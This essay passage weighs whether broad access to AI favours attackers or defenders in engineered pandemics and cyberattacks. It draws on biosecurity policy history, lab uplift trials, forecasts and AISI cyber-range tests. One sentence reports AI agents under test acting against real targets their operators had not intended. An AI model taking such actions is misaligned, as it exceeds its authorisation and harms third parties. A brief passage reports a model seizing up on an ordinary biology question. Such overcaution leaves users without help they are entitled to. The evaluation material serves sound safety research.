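Critics of OpenAI made a very similar objection about AI ten years later. Twenty-one years after the genome was published, there is no public evidence that anyone has used it in an attack. That is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that Joy and Kurzweil were wrong about the danger. It may be that nobody has yet had both the skill and the wish to use the genome this way, and AI could give more people the skill.

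In the next dispute, officials went further and tried to keep research details out of print. In the fall of 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee that advises the US government, reviewed two unpublished papers. Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each made H5N1 bird flu spread more readily among mammals. According to the *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011), the board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. The government could only ask the authors and journals to comply.

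Three months later the board changed its mind, after seeing revised papers and unpublished data and hearing a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's after some corrections. The majority thought Fouchier's paper would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term. They also thought it could help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and feared that withholding it would damage cooperation with countries where bird flu was circulating. The minority thought the paper was "immediately and directly enabling". They doubted it would help much with surveillance, because health officials could not yet detect a highly contagious flu before it had spread.

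The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the research. Its director, Francis Collins, announced in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* (2012) that he and the health secretary agreed with the majority.

Eighteen specialists who had read the whole paper could not agree on whether it would help an attacker. This casts doubt on Altman's private plan, in which a board of five would decide whether a piece of AI research was too dangerous to release. Such a board would also lack the long experience that biologists had with dangerous organisms, since nobody had comparable experience with dangerous AI.

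Both sides of the board agreed on the critical need for a way to share sensitive results only with people who had a legitimate use for them. No such system existed, so the practical choice was to publish everything or withhold the details from everyone. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013) listed stricter options, including federal review before publication and licenses for researchers, but warned that any of them might reduce the number and quality of studies.

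The board itself pointed out that researchers have already done the dangerous work by the time a paper is ready to print, so the government next intervened earlier. In a notice of October 17, the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for *gain-of-function* experiments, which make a pathogen better at causing disease, if they were likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The notice mentioned recent safety failures in American laboratories, so officials were worried about accidents as well as attacks. They hoped to settle on a new policy in less than a year, but the pause lasted more than three years, until NIH lifted it with its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), dated December 19, 2017.

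The pause was therefore in force when Altman wrote about synthetic biology in February 2015, and when OpenAI launched that December. OpenAI was promising to publish as much as possible while the government was refusing to fund certain experiments by other researchers. The comparison is limited because the pause covered a narrow set of experiments with an obvious danger, while OpenAI's early research had no obvious connection with mass death. A funding pause also doesn't bind anyone with other sources of money.

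The dispute continued in July 2026, when the US government prohibited federal funding for what it calls "dangerous gain-of-function research". According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, the new rules may apply to work with any biological agent that could produce certain harmful results, whereas earlier rules relied mainly on lists of agents. All these decisions are evidence of how officials weighed a danger they could not measure. Finding out whether AI gives attackers what they lack requires testing people who use it.

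### What AI adds to a beginner's skill

The main obstacle to a biological attack is a lack of practical skill. An attacker may be able to read everything he needs and still fail in the lab. People worry that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, will provide enough *uplift* to replace years of training. Uplift is how much AI increases a person's ability to do a harmful task, compared with the tools they had before.

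AI models can answer many difficult virology questions. In 2025 Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions like those a virologist might ask a colleague when an experiment has gone wrong. Virologists with internet access averaged about 22 percent on questions chosen to fit their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent on the test.

A high score doesn't mean that the model can take a person through a whole project. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a newer model, describes the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. The report also leaves out the 172 questions (of 279) that require the model to look at images. Scores on the remaining 107 aren't comparable with scores on the full test, so tracking progress from one developer's report to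 the next requires care.

The best evidence on uplift comes from a randomized trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, including o3, with the companies' safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that resemble parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the trial is not known to cause disease.

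The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within what chance would produce. o3 and competing models gave beginners no detectable help in finishing the work, even though o3 had outscored virologists on a written test.

The AI group did somewhat better at particular stages. On one core task, 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the AI may have slightly lowered the success rate or more than doubled it, though a much larger effect is unlikely.

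The participants' behavior suggests why the effect was so small. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and beginners didn't know enough to notice. People who used AI more heavily did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this, and two in five never showed the models a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, which makes sense if the difficulty lies in manual technique.

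It is less clear how reassuring this is. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, but far fewer people succeeded. With so few successes, a trial would detect a true doubling of the odds only 36 percent of the time.

The conditions also differed from a real attacker's. The researchers made the work easier by supplying the laboratory and materials and dividing the work into separate tasks, but a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks and would have better models than those of mid-2025. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have been published.

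The trial also excluded anyone with more than two weeks of experience in the relevant methods. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can ask better questions and recognize bad answers, so AI may help a moderately trained person more than a complete beginner. Fewer people have that training, but they start much closer to the goal. Policymakers who consider only what AI does for novices could overlook them.

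Developers have been more cautious than the trial's main result might suggest. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions for its ChatGPT agent that July, though it said it had no definite evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe harm. So a company may treat a model as having reached its biological danger threshold only because it couldn't show that the model was safe. That summer's trial included models from the Opus 4 series, but its result doesn't contradict Anthropic's decision, because the trial could easily have missed a doubling.

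Outsiders usually have to take the companies' word for such judgments, but SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviewed the unredacted section on chemical and biological risks in Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. SecureBio described its review as the first of its kind, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Ending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research*. The safeguards can also inconvenience ordinary users. In his 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander complained that Anthropic's Claude Fable model seized up when he asked it a biology question, though he added that it had since become slightly more graceful.

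### What experts expect

Nobody can run a trial of an actual epidemic, so estimates of the overall risk have to rely on people's guesses. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with good forecasting records. The experts' median estimate of the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent if an AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

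Even the lower figure, a risk of 0.3 percent a year, compounds to about 14 percent over fifty years, and a risk of 1.5 percent a year compounds to about 53 percent.

Most of the experts thought that AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 had already done so by April 2025. The experts' estimate of a 1.5 percent risk if AI reached the virologists' score may not apply now, because they presumably imagined that an AI with such a score would also be very useful in a laboratory.

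A second survey gives a reason to doubt that. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they were known. The median forecast was that 12 percent of the novices would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 percent with it. Virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 30 and 40 percent. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in many fields, came closest with 8 and 16 percent, but they too expected AI to help much more than it did.

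Experts therefore expected AI to take years longer than it did to pass the virologists' test, but they also overestimated how useful it would be in the lab. Someone who has heard of only one of these mistakes will probably correct their forecasts in the wrong direction.

Parry and colleagues surveyed the forecasters again after the trial, and 65 of them answered. The median chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. (Their definition included laboratory accidents, and outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage even if fewer than 100,000 people died.) When the forecasters imagined a later trial in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, the median rose to 0.7 percent. So they treated beginners' skill as one bottleneck among several, and a fivefold increase in success would only about double the risk. These medians summarize opinions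 and don't measure the risk itself, and the first round of answers varied widely. A quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, which is 200 times as high.

In the first survey, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if the leading models were closed and protected against misuse, and companies that make DNA had to screen their customers and orders. Because the lower estimate assumes both measures, it doesn't show how much of the reduction would remain if anyone could download the AI and only the screening were in place.

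### What the record of attacks can tell us

Alexander had become less worried about open AI by 2026, partly because of the record of past attacks. He noted in his Astral Codex Ten essay that the median number of deaths is zero in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist incidents by private groups and individuals. The list leaves out people the police caught before they released anything. Most of the classic agents don't spread from one victim to the next, so an attacker has to expose each victim directly.

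The better-known cases fit this. Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientifically trained members and several years to work, but its biological attacks killed nobody. It then killed more than a dozen people with a chemical weapon. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefense laboratory. The person who apparently succeeded already had the skill that other attackers lacked, and the fear is that an AI could supply it.

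The median is also the wrong statistic for a danger of this kind. If 999 attacks kill nobody and one kills ten million people, the median death toll is zero and the average is 10,000. A short record can't exclude rare disasters either. If 30 serious attempts have all failed, the chance of success per attempt could still be nearly 10 percent, because a chance that high would produce 30 failures in a row about 4 percent of the time. The record is good evidence that the attack has been hard for the people who tried it with the tools they had, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if one of the bottlenecks disappeared.

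Besides relying on the median, Alexander argued that AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. The first result would be something like an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one. He expected the government to panic and ban everything at that point, long before anyone could wipe out whole towns. He did not think governments would accept precautions before such an attack, so he preferred to save his political effort for other things.

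Alexander also gave the best objection to this. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there might be no attempt in the interval. The chance of that depends heavily on how fast AI improves, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is an attempt every two years on average, and the effectiveness of attacks doubles every four months. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective then takes nine doublings, or three years, and the chance of no attempt in that time is 22 percent. If effectiveness doubles every month, the interval is nine months and the chance is 69 percent. Alexander answered that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking would alarm people in any case.

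Yet the damage from an attack need not grow smoothly. An anthrax mailing campaign that is twice as effective kills twice as many people, but an attacker who switches from a non-contagious disease to a contagious one may go from no deaths to millions in one step. The early failures would look like more evidence that bioterrorists are incompetent. Alexander's warning is likely to come only if attackers keep using the same kinds of weapon and somebody can tell that an AI helped them.

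### Which defenses improve with AI

An attacker who wants to build a virus may need to buy DNA. Many of the companies that make DNA to order for researchers compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Like controls on uranium, these checks restrict access to a material without restricting knowledge.

Researchers have already used AI to expose a weakness in this defense and help repair it. Wittmann and colleagues, a group led by Microsoft researchers, reported in *Science* in October 2025 that freely available AI design tools could rewrite the sequences of dangerous proteins so that screening software often failed to recognize them. They worked only on computers and made none of the proteins. Before publishing, they told the software's makers, who improved it. The improved software caught about 97 percent of the rewritten sequences that seemed most likely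 to work. The journal let an outside organization control access to the group's most sensitive data. The H5N1 board had asked for something like this thirteen years earlier.

This is a fairly good example of what the founders hoped for. The defenders used AI to find the gap first, and one repair could work for every company that installed it. But the weakest-link rule applies to screening, because an attacker can look for the least careful supplier, and better software doesn't help at a company that doesn't use it.

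Only regulation can deal with that company. Screening in the United States began as a voluntary practice. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, found unusually broad support for making it compulsory, from both parties and from the industry. The UK, the European Union and New Zealand are pursuing similar rules. She suggested that if the United States required everyone who sells there to screen orders, foreign companies might adopt screening to keep their customers, without a treaty. She also warned that Congress might fail to act, or that the companies might write rules that suit themselves. The current U.S. policy leaves a large gap. It covers federal grantees, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* notes, but Congress would have to pass a law to cover people who take no federal money.

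If an attacker gets past the screening, the next defense is to detect the disease early. Laboratories can look for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage or in samples from travelers, and AI may help pick out the few unusual results among millions. Somebody still has to collect the samples every week, even in the many years when no new disease appears.

Unlike vaccines, masks, respirators and clean indoor air work before anyone knows what the disease is. Suppose each infected person infects two others after five days, so that the outbreak doubles as before. If protective equipment and air cleaning together prevent 60 percent of infections, each person infects only 0.8 others. An outbreak with 1,000 new infections in one round then has about 12 in a round a hundred days later, even without a vaccine. If they prevent only 30 percent, each person infects 1.4 others, and the outbreak grows about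 840-fold in the same time instead of a million-fold, which is still catastrophic but leaves vaccine makers with a much smaller outbreak to contain.

The calculation assumes that people mix evenly and that everyone keeps up the precautions, and neither is true. It also covers only airborne diseases. Still, it counts against Bostrom's assumption that protection would remain prohibitively expensive. Cleaning the air in many buildings would cost a lot, but ventilation is ordinary technology, and it would also reduce colds and flu.

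| Defense | What wider access to AI might add | What it would still depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of DNA orders | Software that recognizes disguised sequences | Laws that reach every supplier |
| Early detection | Faster sorting of unusual results | Regular sampling, laboratories and steady funding |
| Vaccines | Faster design | Trials, factories, regulators and delivery |
| Protective equipment | Perhaps better designs | Stockpiles, and people willing to wear it |
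| Air cleaning | Perhaps cheaper designs | Installation in millions of buildings |

AI helps defend against engineered pathogens mostly through design or analysis, which a small number of good teams can do for everybody. A vaccine company, a public health agency and a maker of screening software need excellent AI. It is hard to see what the ten-millionth owner of the same AI would add to the defense, and he would be one more person who might misuse it.

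The founders could fairly answer that nobody knows in advance who the good teams are. In 2020 an engineer and the head of a filter company worked out how to make an effective air cleaner from a household fan and a few furnace filters. They shared the design online, and people built it in schools and homes. If more people had AI, there would probably be more inventions like that. But people had to build each air cleaner by hand, and they had months to do it.

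### One holder, several, or everyone

If only one person has a powerful AI and wants to start an epidemic, he has the advantage of surprise, and the disease may spread faster than anyone can make a vaccine. Giving everyone else the same AI on the day of the release would not help much, because they would still lack doses, masks and clean air. A fast-spreading engineered disease is therefore offense-dominant whether one person, several people or millions have the AI. The many-AIs reply fails for this harm as long as the world's other defenses stay roughly as they are.

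The situation is probably safest when several institutions hold the AI. The people who design vaccines and screening software can use it, which provides most of the defensive benefit, and each developer can watch for dangerous requests and refuse them. Few potential attackers have unrestricted access. An accident or a malicious employee could still cause an epidemic, and secrecy doesn't stop attackers who don't need AI.

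When everyone has the AI, the answer depends on how much skill it replaces. Suppose that ten people a year would seriously try to start an epidemic, and that one in a thousand of them could do it unaided. There would then be one capable attempt a century. If AI makes capable people 1.4 times as common, the estimate Hong and colleagues gave for a typical task, there would be one about every 70 years. If AI enables half of those who try, there would be five a year. Open-sourcing the AI might be worth the risk in the first case, but no benefit would make up for the harm in the second.

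The controlled evidence suggests that beginners using the models of mid-2025 were close to the first case. It doesn't show where the models of late 2026 fall. The forecasters expected beginners' success with AI to rise slowly, to a median of 11 percent by 2030, but they had underestimated AI before. Anyone who publishes a downloadable model also has to consider how much better people will get at using it in later years, because the model can't be taken back when a trial gives a worse result.

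Governments could weaken the attacker's advantage without restricting AI by requiring every DNA supplier to screen its orders, paying for early detection, and improving the air in public buildings. If they kept each infected person from infecting more than one other, the disease would die out no matter how many people had the AI. These measures would take years to put in place, though, and an attacker could act before then.

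## Cyberattack: does the attacker keep the advantage?

The founders' reply fits cyberattack much better than engineered disease. A software company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to all its customers the same day, while ending an epidemic takes factories, clinics and months of work in every country the disease reaches. But cyberattackers also face fewer bottlenecks. In the laboratory trial, beginners had to carry out the models' advice by hand, and nearly all failed to complete the core tasks. An AI that breaks into computers can carry out the attack itself, and its owner needs little besides a computer and some money.

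### Finding one flaw or all of them

Attackers get into computers through flaws in programs, through mistakes in how people set up their systems, and through people who give away their passwords. With program flaws, the attacker needs only one that works, while the defender has to close them all. The security researcher Ross Anderson argued from reliability theory that a large number of hard-to-find flaws favors the attacker for this reason, as Rescorla notes in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*

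Suppose a program has 10,000 flaws, and every ten hours of searching turns up one of them at random. An attacker who searches for ten hours has a flaw to use. A defender who searches for 10,000 hours, a thousand times as long, finds nearly a thousand flaws, but the chance that the attacker's flaw is among them is only about one in ten, so the attack will probably still work.

In the defender's favor, each repair, or *patch*, can protect every user of the program against every attacker. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, more searching by both sides eventually helps the defender because flaws are limited in number and can be patched in this way.

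### Whether flaws run out

Fixing 90 flaws in a program removes most of what an attacker could find if the program has 100, but changes almost nothing if it has millions. Publishing a patch may even do harm, because attackers can compare the old program with the new one, work out what was wrong, and attack machines that don't have the patch yet.

Rescorla, a computer security engineer, raised this possibility in 2004. He compared the damage expected when a well-meaning researcher reports a flaw with the damage expected when the researcher keeps quiet. After a report, criminals learn of the flaw and attack unpatched machines, doing damage *c*. If the researcher keeps quiet, the flaw does no damage unless criminals find it themselves, which happens with probability *p*. They then use it secretly, doing extra damage *d* before the public learns of it and damage *c* follows. Reporting reduces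 the expected damage only if *p* × (*c* + *d*) is greater than *c*. If *d* is a quarter of *c*, *p* has to be above 80 percent. When flaws are so numerous that two people rarely find the same one, *p* is close to zero and silence does less harm.

Rescorla then searched a public database of security flaws for signs that programs were running out of undiscovered flaws, and mostly found none. Even under assumptions that favored depletion, half of a program's flaws would remain undiscovered after about two and a half years, and he could not rule out that people would keep finding them at the same rate indefinitely.

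Ozment and Schechter thought the database was too imprecise to settle the question. In *Milk or Wine*, they traced 140 flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers care more than most about security, back to the version that introduced each one. Of these, 87 were already in the code when the study period began in May 1998. People reported 58 of these old flaws in the first half of the seven and a half years and 28 in the second half. Ozment and Schechter estimated that about two thirds of all the old flaws, including undiscovered ones, had been found by the end. So old flaws in OpenBSD were running out, but slowly, and it took more than two and a half years to find the first half of those reported. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had used less data and predicted a faster decline.

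A falling number of reports may also mean that people have stopped looking. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, studied 292 flaws in Mozilla's software and found that the number of fixes rose and fell with the number of people making them. Conversely, the number of known flaws can rise while a program is getting safer, as happened with OpenSSL, which protects much of the internet's traffic. A flaw in it called Heartbleed went unreported for over two years, until 2014. OpenSSL's developers then worked much harder and had fixed 91 flaws by the end of 2016.

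The longest of these studies supports Ozment and Schechter. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues followed OpenBSD for 22 years and the Firefox web browser for nine, and concluded that both had become more secure. Older code improves as people repair it, but new code brings new flaws, and they found that today's programmers do not necessarily write safer code than their predecessors.

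All these studies measured how fast people find flaws, and AI may be much faster. Shi and colleagues counted 1,630 flaws in Firefox over nine years, or about 180 a year. In April 2026 Mozilla said that a single Firefox release fixed 271 flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found. According to gentic.news, the same model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. If so, the flaw had survived nearly the whole period that Ozment, Schechter and Shi's group examined. This doesn't show that the supply is finite, because a better search would find many flaws whether the supply was small or enormous. The number of flaws that the next, stronger model finds in the same code would be more informative.

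In any case, AI raises p, the probability in Rescorla's calculation that someone else will rediscover a flaw, because attackers and defenders who use similar models will tend to find the same ones. Once criminals are likely to find a flaw within weeks, a researcher who keeps quiet about it does little to protect users.

### Installing the patch

A patch protects only the machines that have it. If owners patch half of the remaining exposed machines every 30 days, 85 percent are still open to attack after a week, compared with 20 percent if they patch half every three days.

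| Speed of patching | Still open after 1 day | After 7 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half every 30 days | 98% | 85% | 50% |
| Half every 3 days | 79% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Half every 3 days, but a tenth of owners never patch | 81% | 28% | 10% |

Faster patching can make up for faster attackers. Suppose criminals used to need 30 days to turn a published patch into an attack, and AI cuts this to one day. With the slow patching in the first row, the total time that machines spend exposed to a working attack roughly doubles. If AI also helps owners patch at the speed in the second row, the total falls to about a sixth of its original level. The last row is less encouraging because the remaining tenth of machines stay vulnerable however quickly everyone else patches.

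The WannaCry attack of May 2017 illustrates the delay. WannaCry was a *worm*, a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and it locked people's files and demanded payment. Microsoft had published a patch 59 days earlier. If half of the remaining unpatched machines were patched every 30 days, about a quarter of all machines would still have been vulnerable when the attack began, compared with about one in a million at the faster rate. The worm disrupted at least 81 of the 236 hospital trusts in England's health service, and most of their infected machines ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported.

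A worm can also spread too fast for defenders to patch their machines after its release. In January 2003, the number of machines infected by the Slammer worm initially doubled about every eight and a half seconds, and the worm reached more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. No disease spreads that fast. A patch had been available for six months and protected the machines that had it, but there was no time to install it once the worm was loose. Slammer was easier to remove than a disease, however, because restarting an infected machine cleared it.

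About 7 percent of security fixes to open-source software before 2017 failed to close the hole completely, and nearly 5 percent damaged the program. A hospital therefore has reason to test a patch before installing it on a life-support machine. It would still need to test patches that an AI wrote in minutes, though the AI may help with the testing.

### The machine tournament of 2016

While the founders were arguing that many AIs would restrain a few, DARPA, a US defense research agency, was testing something similar. It held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016. According to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, more than 100 teams had entered. Seven reached the final, each with a machine that had to work without human help on a network cut off from the outside world.

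DARPA gave all seven machines the same specially written programs, which contained flaws. Each machine had to find the flaws, repair its own copies and show that it could break into its rivals' copies. DARPA scored the attacks, the security of the repaired programs and whether those programs still did their jobs, so a machine couldn't win by switching its programs off. The final lasted 96 rounds and a little over nine hours, according to the start and end times in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Mayhem, a Pittsburgh team's machine, won $2 million even though it crashed more than halfway through, as Zurier (2016) reported in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*.

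Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, said in DARPA's *"Mayhem" Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016) that it had clearly proved the principle of cyber defense at machine speed. The next day, in a DARPA announcement (2016), he said that automation might someday overcome "the structural advantages of network offense" and give defenders a fair fight. So he thought that attackers had the advantage in 2016, and hoped that automation would remove it.

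The machines' performance was modest. According to summary figures that Chris Eagle posted in an online discussion, the final had 82 sets of programs, and the machines proved flaws in only 20. In at least five of those, they found unintended flaws. Most were stack overflows, in which a program writes more data than it has reserved space for, a common and well-understood mistake. Stortz (2017), in *Re: DARPA CGC Recap*, complained that DARPA had not released the scoring code or the core of the operating system it used for the final, which prevented a lot of analysis. After the final, the organizers of a contest for human experts invited Mayhem to compete. It was ahead of some teams at times but finished last.

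The contest also made defense easier than it usually is. A machine could install a patch as soon as it had written one. Outside the contest, a hospital may have to interrupt its work to install a patch, and a device's owner might have forgotten that it exists. The contest tested whether machines could find and repair flaws within seconds, but not how long it would take to install the repairs elsewhere.

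DARPA's next contest used ordinary open-source software instead of programs written for a special system. In 2016, machines had mostly found simple mistakes in toy programs. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026) reports that 42 teams competed between 2023 and 2025, with help from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The seven finalists agreed to make their systems public. In the August 2025 final, their systems found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organizers had planted and repaired 43, and they found 18 other flaws that nobody had planted. The contest rewarded only defense, so it couldn't show what the same systems would have achieved for an attacker.

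### Attack tests in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has more directly measured how well AI can carry out cyberattacks, by having it try to take over simulated networks called *cyber ranges*. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking complete control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

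In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* records three successes in ten attempts and an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts a few weeks later, and finished a second range, built around industrial equipment, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten.

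AISI also tracks how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would take. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which AISI published in May 2026, reports that the length of task models completed 80 percent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's November 2025 estimate of the doubling time was eight months. Task length grows almost sixfold in a year at the newer rate, compared with nearly threefold at the earlier one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

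These estimates are uncertain for the most capable models. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI could not tell how much harder a task would have to be before the model failed. To keep the results comparable, AISI also limited how much text each model could process per task, which probably made recent models look weaker than they are.

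The bigger problem is that nobody was defending The Last Ones. The model started with access to the network and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Suppose that in a real company each of the 32 steps carried a 5 percent chance that somebody would notice and stop the attack. Only 19 percent of attacks would then get through all the steps unnoticed, and a 60 percent success rate would fall to about 12 percent. With a 1 percent chance per step, it would fall only to about 43 percent. A range without defenders can't show which figure is closer, or how an attacker would adapt, for example by moving more slowly.

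AISI's newest test, a range called Zero Energy, removed some of these weaknesses. AISI spent five months building it, with stronger protection, including software that watches each machine for suspicious activity, and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The models devised and tested their own methods of attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. At that price, $10,000 would buy nearly 60 attempts, so an attacker who fails against most companies can still afford to keep trying until he succeeds against one.

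AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), since bigger budgets or a human guide might improve it. But other conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. The range had automatic protection but no security staff to respond, and one important Windows defense was off because it didn't work properly in the simulation. The network was also small, with no real users and none of the cloud services most companies rely on.

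AISI's staff had misconfigured a router, which let the models reach protected services sooner than the designers intended. This happened even though a security company had helped build the range and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped review its design. Ordinary companies have surely made many such mistakes, since specialists made one in a small network built to resist attack.

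### Observations outside the tests

Data from real systems show that defenders were too slow even before these models existed. The security company VulnCheck keeps a list of flaws that criminals have used. About 32 percent of those added in the first half of 2025 had been exploited on or before the day they became public, so even immediate patching could not have prevented the first attacks on them. Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches covered exploited flaws in the equipment that connects organizations to the internet. Organizations fully repaired only about 54 percent of these flaws during the year, and the median repair took 32 days. That is no faster than the slow case in the patching table, even though attackers can reach these machines directly.

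Comparable measurements for late 2026 would show whether AI has since helped attackers or defenders more, but they are harder to find than test results. Individual incidents show mainly that attackers are using AI. The Jakarta Post mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but this doesn't show whether the attackers would have failed without AI. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that AI agents being tested at several organizations also acted against real targets in 2026, which their operators had not intended.

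Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports skeptics' argument that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on several cyber tests, yet its release led to no catastrophe. This is decent evidence against the most alarming predictions. It is weaker evidence about open release, because OpenAI can refuse dangerous requests to GPT-5.5 and close criminals' accounts. AISI has found that the best open-weight models are several months behind on such tasks, but anyone can remove their safeguards.

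There is also evidence of successful defense beyond the Firefox repairs. AISI spent two weeks using several leading models to look for mistakes in a test version of its own research platform. Its staff found and fixed several real ones, including a cloud setting that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

Wide access to AI does more for computer security than for biosecurity, so the founders' argument is stronger here than it was for pathogens. The ten-millionth owner of an AI adds little to the search for a vaccine, but he may have a badly configured network that no software company can fix for him, because nobody else has one quite like it. A good AI could check his settings. Wide access helps most when the AI is cheap and simple enough for people who never think about security, since an attacker can often reach a careful company through a careless supplier.

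### Machines that nobody can update

The founders' position is strongest for browsers, phones and large online services. One company controls the program, has a financial reason to protect it, and can send a patch to most users within days, often without their doing anything. Online services are even easier to patch, because the owner changes the program on its own computers. The company can also use AI to look for flaws in new code before release, when no attacker has seen it.

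Hospitals, factories and power companies depend on many machines that are hard to patch. A scanner or an industrial controller may stay in use for decades, long after its maker has gone out of business or stopped writing patches. Even when a patch exists, engineers may have to shut down part of a plant to install it. Many cheap cameras and home routers never get patched because their owners don't know they need it.

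A machine that can't be updated gets less safe as AI improves. Suppose a company checks a medical pump thoroughly with the best AI of 2026 and sells it with no way to update it. In 2036 the pump still has whatever flaws the 2026 model missed, and attackers can search for them with the better models of 2036. More searching by both sides eventually helps the defender only if he can repair the flaws he finds. The pump can't be repaired, so the attacker keeps the advantage whether one person has a powerful AI or everyone does.

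The defender has to protect these machines in other ways, mostly by keeping attackers from reaching them. Peter Haigh, NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, responded to the Zero Energy result in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* summarizes his advice that organizations should deal with flaws within hours instead of days, and take old systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them properly. He admitted that the advice wasn't new. A hospital will also find it hard to follow if its old scanner has to send images to doctors in another building. It can put the scanner behind a newer device that blocks most traffic, but that costs money, and the staff have to keep the new device up to date too.

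### How much an attack can destroy

A cyberattack is a weaker example for the critics than an epidemic, mainly because its losses are usually limited. When each successful attack does limited damage, defenders can focus on the total damage instead of the chance that even one attack succeeds. A thousand attacks costing a million dollars each are as expensive as one costing a billion, and a rich country can survive either.

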